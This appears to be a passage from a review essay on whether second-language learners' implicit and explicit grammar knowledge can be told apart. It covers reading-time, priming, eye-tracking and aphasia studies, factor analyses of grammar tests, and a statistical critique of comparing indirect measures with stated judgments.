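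Jiang and colleagues answered part of the objection in 2011 by comparing Russian and Japanese speakers of English. Russian nouns have plural endings, while Japanese nouns usually don't need them. The Russian speakers slowed down at plural errors and the Japanese speakers did not, so the task can detect sensitivity in people reading a second language. Jiang and colleagues proposed that learners have trouble acquiring an ending that has no counterpart in their first language.

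Later results weaken this explanation. *Determiner-Number Specification and Non-Local Agreement Computation in L1 and L2 Processing* (Cheng, Rothman and Cunnings, 2022) reports that Chinese speakers of English did slow down at agreement errors, even when the words that should agree were far apart. But the participants also judged whether each sentence was acceptable, so, unlike Jiang's readers, they had a reason to look for errors. Tamura lists other studies that attribute the difficulty to learners' proficiency, to the type of agreement, or to whether English treats a noun as countable.

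Tamura also points out that a learner may not react to a plural error either because she doesn't process the *-s* or because she processes it but doesn't connect it with the rest of the sentence. To tell these apart, he used a task with error-free sentences. Participants read a sentence such as "Every boy in school admired the excellent bikes" word by word. When the screen changed color, they said whether it was showing one word or two. The correct answer for "bikes" is "one", but the plural meaning interferes, so people who understand the ending should take longer than they do for "bike".

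In a 2018 study, Tamura found this delay in both native English speakers and Japanese learners. In 2022 he tested whether the delay depends on the kind of noun, because Japanese sometimes adds a plural marker to words for people and animals but very rarely to words for objects. The results from 34 Japanese students did not show that it does.

Japanese speakers showed no reaction to plural errors in one indirect test but a clear reaction to plural meaning in another. The comparison is loose because the participants came from different studies, but it weakens any claim that a learner who doesn't slow down at an error lacks knowledge of the plural. Jiang's results show that his readers did not use the plural to check agreement while reading, but they don't show how much of the plural those readers understood.

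### Delays in listening and repeating

Jiang and his colleagues found a similar gap between native speakers and learners when people listened instead of reading. In a 2010 word-monitoring study, they tested native speakers of English and learners whose first languages were Chinese, Russian and Spanish. The errors were in the past tense, as in "Last month we purchase another company in the same area". After an error, native speakers pressed the button 98 ms later for regular verbs and 111 ms later for irregular ones. The learners also responded later after errors, but their delays were not statistically reliable.

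A small, unreliable delay may still mean that some learners reacted to the errors, or that all of them reacted weakly. The task also depends on how well a person follows spoken English, since a learner who doesn't hear the end of "purchased" can't react when it is missing. Jiang and colleagues also got clearer effects when a short phrase such as "last month" set the time than when a clause such as "after they went home" did.

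In shadowing, another task that Jiang describes, people repeat a word as soon as they hear it. Guillelmon and Grosjean played French phrases to monolinguals and to two groups of English–French bilinguals. The early bilinguals had begun using both languages regularly at about five, and the late bilinguals at about 24. The gender is correct in *la jolie glace* ("the nice mirror") and wrong in *le joli glace*, while the first word of *leur jolie glace* ("their nice mirror") doesn't indicate gender. Monolinguals and early bilinguals repeated *glace* faster after the correct gender than after the neutral phrase, and more slowly after the wrong one. The late bilinguals were equally fast in all three cases.

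A task can also miss knowledge that people have. In sentence matching, participants decide whether two sentences are identical, and an error should slow them down. Yet native speakers of English were sensitive to only some types of error. In his own research, Jiang noticed that participants compared the sentences one word at a time, so they could answer without processing the whole sentence. We wouldn't conclude that native speakers don't know their own language because they failed to react to an error, and we should be just as cautious with learners.

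None of these experiments shows a learner slowing down at an error and then accepting the sentence, which would be the counterpart of the French students' N400. A study of native speakers comes closer. Pearlmutter and colleagues tracked their eye movements and found that they took longer to read "The key to the cabinet were rusty from many years of disuse" than the correct version, although nobody had told them to look for errors. Jiang writes that such slowing often happens without the reader's awareness. But a reader could also notice the mistake and carry on because her task was to understand the sentence, so an experimenter has to ask her whether she noticed it.

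### How priming reveals structure

Priming experiments instead test which sentences a person treats as alike. Suppose that hearing sentence B makes someone more likely to say sentence A than hearing sentence C does. According to Branigan and Pickering, her representation of A must then have more in common with B's than with C's. Experimenters can vary what the sentences share to work out which shared features cause the effect.

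Kathryn Bock ruled out repeated words as the cause of priming. English speakers can say "The girl is handing a paintbrush to the man" or "The girl is handing the man a paintbrush". After hearing "The secretary baked the cake for her boss", they more often chose the version with "to", even though the sentence about the cake does not contain that word. Bock and Loebell then ruled out rhythm. "Susan brought a book to Stella" made speakers more likely to use the version with "to", but "Susan brought a book to study", which has the same rhythm and a different structure, did not. Meaning cannot explain all of the effect either. Dutch speakers can put the equivalents of "was" and "blocked" in either order without changing the meaning, and they tended to repeat the order they had just encountered.

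Only the arrangement of phrases remains, and few speakers could describe it. Branigan and Pickering add that priming also occurs in people with amnesia, so a speaker probably doesn't need to remember the earlier sentence consciously. This is good evidence of implicit knowledge. But an English speaker would say that either paintbrush sentence is fine, so her judgment and her priming agree. Priming adds detail about how she builds the sentence.

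### Is priming better evidence than judgments?

Branigan and Pickering want this extra detail to change how linguists work. One of their complaints about acceptability judgments is that the same judgment can have several causes, since people also reject grammatical sentences that are too hard to follow. Linguists disagree about whether "What did who visit?" breaks a rule or is just hard to process, and they can't tell from the judgment alone.

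A second complaint is that even perfectly reliable judgments show only whether a sentence belongs to the language, not how its words group together. Linguists therefore use further tests, such as checking which words a speaker can leave out, but these tests sometimes give absurd results. In "China is a country Tom wants to visit, and he will if he can", the missing words after "will" are "visit China". The test therefore implies that "visit" and "China" form a unit in the first half of the sentence, where they are at opposite ends. Researchers also cannot use judgments to study people who are unable to give them, including children under three.

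Many of the usual faults of judgment studies, such as asking one linguist about a handful of sentences, disappear in a properly controlled experiment. Branigan and Pickering would keep using judgments to develop hypotheses and use priming to test them. Where the two disagree, they would generally trust priming. They argue that explaining a priming effect is unlikely to depend on assumptions about how people process sentences, whereas explaining a judgment or a reading time usually does.

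Several critics dispute this last claim. Martin, Huettig and Nieuwland (2017), in *Can structural priming answer the important questions about language?*, object that priming doesn't let researchers observe representations directly and that its effects, too, can have more than one source. They argue that priming draws on implicit memory, which may differ from whatever people use to understand a sentence as it unfolds. Slevc and Ivanova (2017) make a related point in the title of their reply, *The relationship between priming and linguistic representations is mediated by processing constraints*. Branigan and Pickering themselves note that a child may represent a complex structure but be unable to produce it, and so won't repeat it. The absence of priming would then be as ambiguous as the absence of a delay in Jiang's reading task.

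Other critics accept the method but question what Branigan and Pickering conclude from it. Ziegler, Snedeker and Wittenberg (2017), in *Priming is swell but its far from simple*, find the effects too varied to support Branigan and Pickering's model of grammar. Koring and Reuland, in *What structural priming can and cannot reveal*, draw different conclusions from the same findings. Lester, Du Bois and colleagues (2017) agree that priming should replace judgments but reject the idea that syntax works independently of particular words. If researchers can agree on the priming data and still disagree about the grammar behind them, priming has one of the problems that Branigan and Pickering found in judgments.

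Two further replies recommend using more kinds of evidence. Rowland and Monaghan (2017), in *Developmental psycholinguistics teaches us that we need multi-method, not single-method, approaches*, base this recommendation on research on children. *Don't forget neurobiology* agrees that acceptability judgments should lose their special status, and calls for measuring brain activity as well as behavior. Using several kinds of evidence seems safer, since priming can't show whether a person noticed a mistake.

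### Priming by faulty sentences

Priming and judgments could show different patterns if people reused the structure of sentences they would call bad. Ivanova, Branigan and colleagues (2017) tested sentences that were missing a verb, like the title of their paper, *Do you what I say?* Participants read these sentences and then described pictures. The faulty sentences influenced participants' choice of structure as strongly as well-formed ones did.

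People's judgments of these sentences need not conflict with the priming effect. Ivanova and colleagues think that readers fill in the missing part and build the complete structure. A reader can do that and still know that the verb is missing, just as a teacher can understand a sentence while correcting it. The priming effect shows that the reader recovered a structure, not that she missed the error or secretly considers the sentence grammatical.

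Branigan and Pickering also warn of an effect that can be mistaken for priming. After encountering one rare or awkward structure, speakers may become more willing to produce another, even if the two have little in common. An experimenter who uses bad sentences therefore has to show that people are repeating a particular structure and haven't just relaxed their standards.

### Eye movements in an artificial grammar

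A made-up grammar removes some of the uncertainty about what people know, because nobody has seen it before the experiment. *Eye-movements in Implicit Artificial Grammar Learning* (Silva, Inácio and colleagues, 2017) used strings of the letters M, S, V, R and X, with rules for which letters could follow which. For example, MSVRXVS obeyed the rules, but MSXRXVS broke them at the third letter.

Participants thought they were doing a memory test. On each of five days, they saw pairs of strings and said whether the two were the same. All the strings followed the rules, but nobody mentioned that rules existed. In the first experiment, 30 people said which new strings they liked, both before and after this training. The researchers then told them about the rules and asked them to sort a final set into grammatical and ungrammatical strings by gut feeling.

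| Test | Correct | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Liking, before training | 49% | −0.05 |
| Liking, after training | 59% | 0.54 |
| Grammaticality, after training | 63% | 0.88 |

None of the 30 people could state rules that fully matched the grammar. When asked to write new grammatical strings, 17 produced none, yet they still judged 62% of the final set correctly. They judged by feel, using knowledge of the grammar that they could not put into words.

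After training, participants also spent a larger share of their viewing time on a letter that broke the rules than on the legal letter in the matching string. A smaller difference existed before training, when they could not have known the rules, so the increase is the evidence of learning. The length of the first look at the letter did not change, and the effect appeared in measures that included return visits, contrary to the usual expectation about implicit knowledge.

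In the second experiment, another 28 people had the same kind of training but made no judgments during six tests. They simply looked at strings while a camera recorded their eyes. Their eye movements came to differ between the two kinds of string, but only weakly. Silva and colleagues compared each of the five later tests with the first and found one significant difference, in viewing time on the fourth day. Straight after the last test, the same people judged new strings and got 65% right, with a d′ of 0.90. Their eye movements differed more clearly between the two kinds of string while they were judging.

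Eye movements showed learning even when people weren't asked for a judgment, but the effect was stronger when they were. Silva and colleagues suggest that people without a task paid too little attention or didn't analyze the order of the letters. A simpler possibility is that people look back at a letter that seems wrong when they have to decide whether a string is grammatical, so the stronger effect may come partly from making the judgment.

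Silva and colleagues describe an experiment by Wilson and colleagues that found an even larger gap. Monkeys and people heard sequences of sounds from an artificial grammar. The monkeys looked longer towards the loudspeaker when a sequence broke the rules. The people did not, but they could tell the sequences apart when asked, so asking was a more sensitive test than measuring how long they looked, at least for human adults.

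### Aphasia

People can also judge grammar better than they use it. Linebarger, Schwartz and Saffran (1983) tested four people with aphasia, a language impairment caused by brain damage. The patients' speech lacked many small words and endings, and they had trouble with sentences whose meaning depends on grammar, such as those in which either person could have performed the action. When asked to judge sentences, they still recognized many kinds of error, such as "He came my house at noon". They did worse with some others, including mismatched tag questions like "The little boy fell down, didn't it?" The errors they recognized were evidence against many researchers' conclusion that such patients had lost their knowledge of syntax.

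The researchers later argued that such patients can work out the structure of a sentence but have difficulty using it to decide who did what to whom. The judgments revealed knowledge that the comprehension tests had missed. This result differs from the ones in learners because comprehension is not an indirect measure of sensitivity to errors.

The psychologist Lorraine Tyler reported a closer parallel in 1988. Her patient RH spoke fluently but understood speech poorly. In a word-monitoring task, he responded more slowly to a word that came just after an anomaly, as healthy listeners do, but he did badly when Tyler asked him to judge whether such sentences were anomalous. Reading experiments with learners have mostly failed to show this pattern of slowing down at errors that people cannot reliably report. One patient with brain damage is weak evidence about healthy readers, and RH may have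 had trouble with the act of judging itself.

The table lists the experiments in this group that allow a comparison. The two measures are rarely on the same scale, so the last column is based on which one showed the clearer effect.

| Population | Stated judgment or test | Other measure | Which showed more knowledge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese learners of English (Jiang) | Written test of the plural: perfect | Self-paced reading: no reliable slowing | Written test |
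| Adults trained on letter strings, judging them (Silva and colleagues) | d′ of 0.54 to 0.88 after training | Eye movements: clear effect | Neither clearly |
| Adults trained on letter strings, first only looking (Silva and colleagues) | d′ of 0.90 when later asked | Eye movements while only looking: weak effect | Judgment |
| Adults hearing an artificial grammar (Wilson and colleagues) | Told sequences apart | Looking towards the loudspeaker: no effect | Judgment |
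| Four patients with aphasia (Linebarger and colleagues) | Recognized many kinds of error | Comprehension: poor | Judgment |
| RH, a patient with aphasia (Tyler) | Poor at judging anomalies | Word monitoring: normal pattern of delays | Word monitoring |

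## Are there two kinds of knowledge, or one kind tested in two ways?

A learner who passes one test of a grammar rule and fails another may have two kinds of knowledge, with each test drawing mainly on one of them, or a single kind that one test brings out better. Jiang's Chinese speakers of English, who did well on a written test of the plural but didn't slow down at plural errors, fit either description. Psychologists and linguists have disagreed about this for decades, and much of the dispute is about whether any test can separate the two kinds.

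### Theories with two systems

In the early 1980s, the linguist Stephen Krashen argued that adults develop a second language in two separate ways, which he called acquisition and learning. Acquisition happens when people understand messages in the language, and it builds the implicit knowledge they use to speak. Learning is the study of rules, and he thought the explicit knowledge it produces was useful mainly for checking and correcting. On this view, a student who has memorized the past tense rule can add a missing *-ed* when she revises an essay, but her fluency comes from hearing and reading English she understands.

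The neuroscientist Michael Ullman bases a similar division on the brain's memory systems. Declarative memory stores facts and personal experiences, and depends on the hippocampus and neighboring areas. Procedural memory supports skills and habits, and depends on circuits linking the frontal lobes with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. *An fMRI validation study of the word-monitoring task* (Suzuki, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) describes a meta-analysis of 24 brain-imaging studies of adults learning grammar. The hippocampal areas were significantly active only in groups given explicit training, such as an explanation of the rules. Groups without such training showed more activity in the frontal and basal ganglia circuits.

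Ullman's two systems, declarative and procedural memory, don't correspond exactly to explicit and implicit knowledge. Explicit knowledge always depends on declarative memory, but declarative memory may also hold knowledge a person isn't aware of. Implicit knowledge can come from several sources besides procedural memory, including priming. A brain scan can therefore suggest which memory system a person is using, but it can't show whether she is aware of what she knows.

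The third source of the two-system idea is the psychologist Arthur Reber, who introduced the term "implicit learning" in 1967. He had people study strings of letters that followed hidden rules and then sort new strings by whether they followed the same rules, as Silva and colleagues did later. In one such grammar, MTTV is legal but MXVT is not. His participants did better than chance but could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously worked out the abstract structure of the grammar, and many researchers took the experiment as a small-scale model of how children learn a language.

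### Can one kind help to build the other?

Even researchers who agree that there are two kinds of knowledge disagree about how the two interact. This is called the interface question, and the answer affects how much time teachers should spend on grammar rules. Kim and Godfroid (2023) review the main positions in *The interface of explicit and implicit second-language knowledge*.

Krashen holds that explicit knowledge does not turn into implicit knowledge. Robert DeKeyser gives explicit knowledge a much larger role, because he sees a language as a skill like any other. A learner might begin with the rule that English verbs take *-s* after "he" or "she", apply it slowly at first, and after long practice apply it without effort. DeKeyser says this happens because repeated use of one memory system allows another to develop gradually, not because explicit knowledge becomes implicit, as people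 often describe it. The learner can therefore keep the rule she started with.

Nick Ellis (not the Rod Ellis of the judgment tests) thinks that people learn most of a language by unconsciously keeping track of how often patterns occur. They can't do this with a pattern they never notice. In "Yesterday I walked", for example, the first word shows that the event is past, so a learner has little reason to notice the *-ed*. Explicit knowledge can draw her attention to the ending, and she can then start tracking it unconsciously.

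An eye-tracking experiment by Cintrón-Valentín and Nick Ellis supports this idea. English speakers learning some Latin could tell when an event happened from either an adverb or a verb ending. Three groups received instruction that drew their attention to form, and they looked at the verbs more than an uninstructed group did. The uninstructed group looked at the verbs less and less. People who spent a larger share of training looking at one kind of cue were also more sensitive to it later. But Andringa and Curcic found no such benefit when they taught people a rule that would have helped them predict what came next in a sentence. The instructed group's eye movements were similar to those of people who had not learned the rule.

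### Rod Ellis's five tests

Researchers need to measure the two kinds of knowledge separately to find out whether one helps the other. Rod Ellis tried to do this in 2005 by giving learners and native speakers five tests of the same points of English grammar. Two were the timed and untimed judgments described earlier. In the third, participants heard a statement, said whether they agreed with it, and then repeated it in correct English. Some statements contained errors, so a participant who corrected one without being told about it presumably had some command of the rule. In the fourth, participants read a story twice and had three minutes to retell it. In the fifth, they chose the rule that explained an error and identified parts of speech and other grammatical features.

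Ellis expected people to rely on implicit knowledge when they were under time pressure or focused on meaning. He expected the untimed judgments and the test of rules to encourage them to use explicit knowledge. The learners' scores fell into two groups, much as he had predicted. One group contained repetition, retelling and timed judgments, and the other contained the test of rules and the untimed judgments of faulty sentences. Scores on the test of rules correlated at about 0.65 with those untimed judgments, but at below 0.3 with each of the other three tests.

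The division was less clear in Ellis's first analysis, which included all the untimed judgments, and these were related to both groups of tests. He got a cleaner result by leaving out the grammatical sentences, after seeing that scores on them behaved more like the measures of implicit knowledge. This difference is plausible, since a learner doesn't need a rule to accept a good sentence but may look for one when rejecting a bad sentence. But he made the change after looking at the data, so the second analysis is weaker support for his original prediction.

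### What a factor analysis can and cannot show

Ellis's method is one of a family of techniques, often called factor analysis, that start from the correlations between people's scores. If students who do well in physics also tend to do well in chemistry, and marks in French and Spanish rise and fall together, a factor analysis might explain the four marks with two underlying quantities, or factors. A test's loading on a factor is the strength of the connection between them. If only one factor connects two tests, their expected correlation is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 give a correlation of 0.56. If the actual correlation is much higher, the tests must have something else in common.

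The factor analysis doesn't show what the tests in a factor have in common. Ellis called his second factor explicit knowledge, but the test of rules and the untimed judgments of faulty sentences also have a similar format, since both give people unlimited time to think about what is wrong with a written sentence. The factor could reflect this format, a kind of knowledge, or both.

In a confirmatory factor analysis, researchers decide in advance which tests belong to which factor, then check how closely their model reproduces the observed correlations. Even if the match is good, a different model could match them equally well. *The Inadequate Use of Confirmatory Factor Analysis in Second Language Acquisition Validation Studies* (Vafaee and Kachinske, 2019) reexamined three studies that had supported Ellis's division: Ellis and Loewen's confirmatory analysis of Ellis's data, Bowles's study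 of 30 people tested in Spanish, and Zhang's study of university students of English.

The table compares the original two-factor models with two alternatives. One has a single factor, which Vafaee and Kachinske call language knowledge. The other adds a link between the test of rules and the untimed judgments to allow for their similar format. The last three columns show chi-square values, which measure how badly a model fits, so lower is better.

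| Original study | Correlation between the two factors | Two factors | One factor | One factor plus a link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ellis and Loewen | 0.51 | 1.47 | 32.5 | 1.47 |
| Bowles | 0.89 | 4.31 | 4.34 | 4.31 |
| Zhang | 0.86 | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.06 |

In the data from Bowles and Zhang, people who scored high on one factor nearly always scored high on the other, and a single factor fits about as well as two. Ellis's data clearly require more than a single factor. But a single factor plus a link between two of the tests fits them exactly as well as his two-factor model, because a second factor with only two tests is mathematically equivalent to a link between them. Scores from these five tests could therefore never show whether the addition to the single factor reflects explicit knowledge or the format of the tests.

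Finding one factor doesn't prove there is only one kind of knowledge either. People with long arms tend to have long legs, so a factor analysis of body measurements might find a single factor for size, even though arms and legs are different. Similarly, a learner who spends more time on English may gain both implicit and explicit knowledge. Vafaee and Kachinske assume that the two kinds are distinct in the mind, and object only to the claim that these tests measure them separately.

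### Implicit knowledge or fast explicit knowledge?

In 2015, Aline Godfroid and colleagues repeated Ellis's timed and untimed judgment tests with 20 native and 40 non-native speakers of English, and tracked their eyes. Time pressure made the non-native speakers look back at earlier words less often, but had no such effect on the native speakers. We would expect this if the learners had been using the extra time to check sentences deliberately. The result suggests that the two tests involve different processes, but it doesn't show that the learners relied on implicit knowledge when they had to hurry, because they might still have used conscious rules they had practiced enough to apply quickly.

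*Validating Grammaticality Judgment Tests* (Vafaee, Suzuki and Kachinske, 2016) compared timed and untimed judgments with self-paced reading and word monitoring. The best of the 20 models put both kinds of judgment and a test of rules on one factor, and the two reaction-time tasks on another. The correlation between the factors was only 0.26. Vafaee and colleagues concluded that timed and untimed judgments both measure explicit knowledge, but at different levels.

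The objection about test formats applies here too, because judgments are scored for accuracy while the other two tasks measure delays. Vafaee and colleagues considered one-factor models that allowed for shared methods, and their own model fitted better. But none of their tests combined reaction times with a question about grammar, which would have helped to separate the effect of the kind of measurement from the effect of the kind of knowledge.

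Suzuki and DeKeyser (2017), in *The Interface of Explicit and Implicit Knowledge in a Second Language*, studied 100 advanced speakers of Japanese living in Japan. They distinguished implicit knowledge from what they call automatized explicit knowledge, which a person is aware of but can use quickly. They measured automatized explicit knowledge with timed judgments and a timed fill-in-the-blank test. They measured implicit knowledge with self-paced reading, word monitoring, and a task that tracked where people looked in a scene while listening to a sentence.

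People with a greater aptitude for explicit learning had more automatized explicit knowledge, and those with more of this knowledge had more implicit knowledge. Suzuki and DeKeyser interpret this as evidence that studying rules can eventually contribute to implicit knowledge, as DeKeyser's theory predicts. But they tested everyone at one point in time, so they couldn't observe one kind of knowledge leading to the other. Kim and Godfroid also point out that a model in which automatized explicit knowledge didn't influence implicit knowledge fitted the data about as well.

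The three measures of implicit knowledge were only weakly related, which is a problem if they measure the same thing. In the dissertation behind the study, *Using New Measures of Implicit L2 Knowledge to Study the Interface*, Suzuki (2015) found acceptable agreement only among people who had lived in Japan longer. Perhaps implicit knowledge takes years to develop, and the newer arrivals didn't yet have enough to measure. If so, researchers who test less experienced learners may be comparing explicit knowledge with noise.

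Researchers can also judge what a test measures by seeing who does well on it. In a common test of implicit learning, people respond to a series of positions on a screen, and some get faster because they pick up a hidden sequence. Suzuki and colleagues describe studies in which people who were good at this were also more sensitive to errors in word monitoring. However, in a 2021 study of 131 non-native English speakers, Godfroid and Kim found that this ability predicted scores on timed accuracy tests but not on reaction-time measures. They therefore support Ellis's view that timed judgments measure implicit knowledge, while Vafaee and colleagues concluded the opposite.

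Brain imaging has not settled the matter. Suzuki and colleagues scanned advanced learners and native speakers of Japanese during word monitoring, and both groups used areas associated with procedural memory. Native speakers activated the premotor cortex, which is important once a skill has become automatic, while learners activated part of the basal ganglia involved in earlier stages of learning a skill. This suggests that word monitoring draws on procedural skill. But only the learners' aptitude for explicit learning predicted how much errors slowed them down, so the skill may have begun with conscious rules.

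### One body of knowledge

Another criticism concerns Reber's letter strings. Perruchet (2008), in *Implicit Learning*, reviews evidence that people could sort them without knowing the whole grammar. In a 1990 experiment, Perruchet and Pacteau showed one group complete strings and another group only the letter pairs that made them up. Both groups later judged new strings about equally well. A participant who remembers that MT is common and has never seen MX can reject MXVT without knowing the wider rules.

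Reber and his colleague Allen had noticed in 1978 that participants could often describe which pairs of letters were allowed, but they treated this as separate from the real, unconscious knowledge of the grammar. If knowing the letter pairs was enough to do the task, however, participants were describing the knowledge they used. Letter pairs don't explain everything, because people still do better than chance when experimenters replace every letter with a new one. They must recognize something more general, such as a pattern of repetition.

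*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) proposed two criteria that an experiment should meet before anyone concludes that learning was unconscious. The information criterion requires the experimenter to ask about the information that actually improved people's performance. The sensitivity criterion requires the test of awareness to pick up all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much as the performance test does.

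Shanks and St. John applied both criteria to an experiment in which Lewicki and colleagues asked people to find a target in one of four quarters of a screen. The target's position on every seventh trial depended on a complex rule involving four earlier trials. Participants got faster at the seventh trial and slowed down when the rule changed, but none could state the rule. Shanks and St. John noticed that the target's position on the sixth trial alone helped predict its position on the seventh. After a target in one particular quarter, for instance, the next target was twice as likely to appear in two of the quarters as in the other two. A person who had learned only this would respond faster, but Lewicki and colleagues would not have counted it as awareness. Lewicki and colleagues also asked people to state the rule in words, without the screen and keys that might have reminded them of what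 they knew.

Low motivation can also make a test of awareness less sensitive. Reed and Johnson found that people who had learned a sequence of positions could not recognize it afterwards. Shanks and Johnstone repeated the procedure but paid participants for each correct answer, and those participants recognized the sequence very well.

The French students' early N400 may not meet the information criterion. If it reflected only how familiar certain strings were, the experimenters should have asked the students which strings looked familiar instead of which were real words.

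Shanks and St. John assume that people have one source of conscious knowledge, which may show up in one test but not another. They accept that people can learn by forming rules or by memorizing examples, but found no satisfactory evidence that either happens unconsciously. Other psychologists with a single-system view accept that knowledge can begin as implicit. In their account, which Kim and Godfroid summarize, a person becomes aware of what she has learned as her representation of it grows stronger and more stable.

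Both versions can explain why tests disagree, whether learners first show knowledge in their brain responses, as with the French words, or on the written test, as with Jiang's plurals. The single-system view can explain either result without a second store of knowledge, as long as the tests differ in difficulty and in what else they require. This flexibility is also a weakness, because we can always suggest some difference between two tests after seeing the results.

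It would be harder to explain a case in which the same change helped one kind of learning and harmed the other. Hayes and Broadbent seemed to find one in 1988. Participants tried to make a computer-simulated person friendlier by choosing how to behave towards it. In one version of the task, it reacted to their latest choice, and they could explain how it worked. In the other, it reacted to the choice before that, and they couldn't explain it. When the rule changed, people with nothing else to do had more trouble adapting in the second version, while people who had to produce random letters or digits at the same time had more trouble in the first. Green and Shanks repeated the experiment in 1993 and found no such reversal.

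Perruchet, who is equally critical of the evidence for unconscious learning, doesn't conclude that all learning is conscious. People may pass a recognition test because an old item feels easier to process, which is an implicit influence. He also describes an experiment he ran with Vinter on drawing circles. People usually draw clockwise when they start near the bottom and counterclockwise when they start near the top. After participants practiced the opposite combinations, their own drawings changed for a long time. Even if they had noticed the pattern in the practice, they had no reason to copy it. Knowledge can therefore affect what people do without their deliberately using it, whether or not they can describe it.

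### The dispute since 2022

Kim and Godfroid addressed one shortcoming of earlier work by following the same learners over time. They gave versions of Ellis's five tests to 149 non-native English speakers at an American university, and tested 122 of them again about 11 weeks later. Students with more explicit knowledge at the start had more implicit knowledge at the end, even after accounting for their initial implicit knowledge. The effect was moderate: each additional standard deviation of explicit knowledge predicted about a third of a standard deviation more implicit knowledge. Implicit knowledge predicted later explicit knowledge about as strongly. Students who spent more of their time on the meaning of English than on its forms did not gain more implicit knowledge, contrary to what Krashen would predict.

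These results depend on Ellis's interpretation of the tests. If Vafaee and colleagues are right about timed judgments, part of what Kim and Godfroid call implicit knowledge is explicit knowledge that students can use quickly. Two factors fitted the scores better than one at the start of the semester, but with almost no difference at the end. Kim and Godfroid also compared their model with a plain one-factor model, and a one-factor model with a link between the two explicit tests would have fitted the scores exactly as well as theirs.

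The number of factors may also depend on how people learned the language. *Measuring Teenage Learners' Automatized, Explicit, and/or Implicit Knowledge* (2024) reports results from 213 learners of English aged 13 and 14 in Austria and Sweden. In Austria, where learning was more explicit, the results showed a division like the one Ellis found. There was some evidence that a single factor fitted better in Sweden, where learning was more implicit. If this difference is real, the results of a factor analysis partly depend on how the test-takers learned the language. Students who have studied many rules but had little conversation can be good at one group of tests and poor at the other, while those who learn mostly from exposure may improve at both together.

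Roehr-Brackin's (2022) research agenda, *Explicit and implicit knowledge and learning of an additional language*, still listed finding valid measures, particularly of implicit knowledge, as the field's first task. *Beyond a unidimensional view* (2026) questions the concepts as well as the tests. It draws on research in which unconscious knowledge gradually becomes conscious with experience, and objects to treating implicit and explicit knowledge as two ends of a single line along which learners move back and forth. Instead, it proposes, as a working hypothesis, several layers of conscious and unconscious knowledge. To test this model, researchers will need to measure awareness separately from speed, which the timed tests have not yet done.

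## Could the dissociation be a product of how it is measured?

Much of the dissociation could be a product of how it is measured. Experimenters usually compare a statistically significant difference in an indirect measure (brain responses or reaction times) with judgments that look like guesses, and conclude that the indirect measure detected knowledge the judgments missed. But a difference can be highly significant and still reveal very little about any single sentence. When psychologists who study vision put both kinds of measure on one scale, the advantage of the indirect measure mostly disappeared. Rough calculations suggest that it would also be small or absent in the best-known experiments with language learners.

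### Guessing a baby's sex from its weight

Meyen, Zerweck and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Research on Unconscious Priming*, explain the mistake with an example about birth weights. Newborn boys weigh about 100 g more than newborn girls on average, but weights vary a great deal within each sex. Someone guessing a baby's sex from its weight alone will be right about 55% of the time, which is a d′ of 0.25. But if she records the weights of 3,000 girls and 3,000 boys, a researcher who compares the two averages will find an unmistakable difference.

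The guesses and the written weights contain exactly the same information. The results look like a dissociation, with poor guesses but a clear effect, only because the researcher analyzed the two in different ways.

To calculate d′, we divide the difference between the averages by the spread of the individual weights. A difference of 100 g and a d′ of 0.25 imply a spread of about 400 g. A significance test divides the same 100 g by the uncertainty of the averages, which is only about 10 g with this many babies. The two results are related by

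t ≈ d′ × √(n/2)

where n is the number of observations in each group and t is the difference in units of its own uncertainty. Researchers usually treat a t above about 2 as significant. Here it is nearly 10. Since t grows with n and d′ does not, any d′ above zero becomes significant with enough data. A d′ of 0.05, which corresponds to 51% correct guesses, gives a t of 3.5 with 10,000 observations of each kind.

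Franz and von Luxburg (2014), in *Unconscious lie detection as an example of a widespread fallacy in the Neurosciences*, had already found a real case, in which a statistically significant difference of 4.4 ms was tiny compared with the 146.5 ms by which individual reaction times varied.

The usual inference is valid if people's true sensitivity on the stated judgment is exactly zero, because an indirect effect requires some sensitivity. But an experiment can only show that sensitivity on the stated judgment is close to zero, and sensitivity on the indirect measure may be just as close.

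### Numbers hidden between letters

Most of the evidence comes from masked priming, in which experimenters flash something too briefly for people to see it clearly and test whether it affects their next response. In an influential 1998 experiment, Dehaene and colleagues showed a number for 43 ms between strings of random letters, followed by a second number that was easy to see. Participants said whether the second number was larger or smaller than 5. They answered about 24 ms faster when both numbers were on the same side of 5. Other participants tried to tell the hidden numbers from random letters, and their d′ was only 0.2. Dehaene and colleagues concluded that people had processed the meaning of numbers they were not conscious of.

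To compare the two tasks, Franz and von Luxburg turn the reaction times into guesses. They classify responses faster than the participant's median as following a matching number and slower ones as following a mismatch, then calculate d′ from the hits and false alarms. They prove that no other way of guessing from the times does better on average if matches and mismatches are equally common and the two sets of times have the same bell-shaped spread.

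Meyen and colleagues repeated the reaction-time part of the experiment with 24 people, who each completed 256 trials of both tasks. Participants responded 12 ms faster after a matching number, and the effect was highly significant. The median split of the reaction times gave a d′ of 0.25. When the same people had to say whether the hidden number was larger or smaller than 5, their d′ was 0.26.

The original experiment collected much less data on identifying the hidden items (seven people, 112 trials each) than on reaction times (12 people, 512 trials each). When Meyen and colleagues cut their own data to seven participants with 112 trials each, the stated answers were no longer significantly better than chance, although d′ was 0.31. They also simulated experiments of the original size in which both tasks had a true d′ of 0.25. In 49% of these, the usual reasoning would have led researchers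 to report an advantage that did not exist.

A yes-or-no answer also doesn't record how confident a person is. Someone with a faint suspicion and someone who is almost certain both have to say "yes", while a reaction time can vary by degrees. Most grammar judgments in the learner experiments have the same limitation.

### Fifteen influential studies

Trial-by-trial data from older experiments are often unavailable, so Meyen and colleagues worked out how to estimate d′ from published statistics. Their method requires an assumption about how much people differ in sensitivity, and they chose a value that favored the indirect measures. They reanalyzed 15 influential studies containing 44 comparisons. The original researchers had found an indirect task advantage in every one.

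The indirect measure was significantly more sensitive in only eight comparisons, and the stated judgment was more sensitive in one. Another 35 showed no significant difference. Under a more realistic assumption, the indirect measure was more sensitive in seven comparisons and the stated judgment in three.

The 35 inconclusive comparisons do not show that the two measures were equally sensitive. An experiment the size of Dehaene's would have only a 46% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.25, so the reanalysis could easily have missed real advantages. Meyen and colleagues accept that indirect task advantages may exist, and cite an earlier experiment with colored shapes that found one using a proper comparison.

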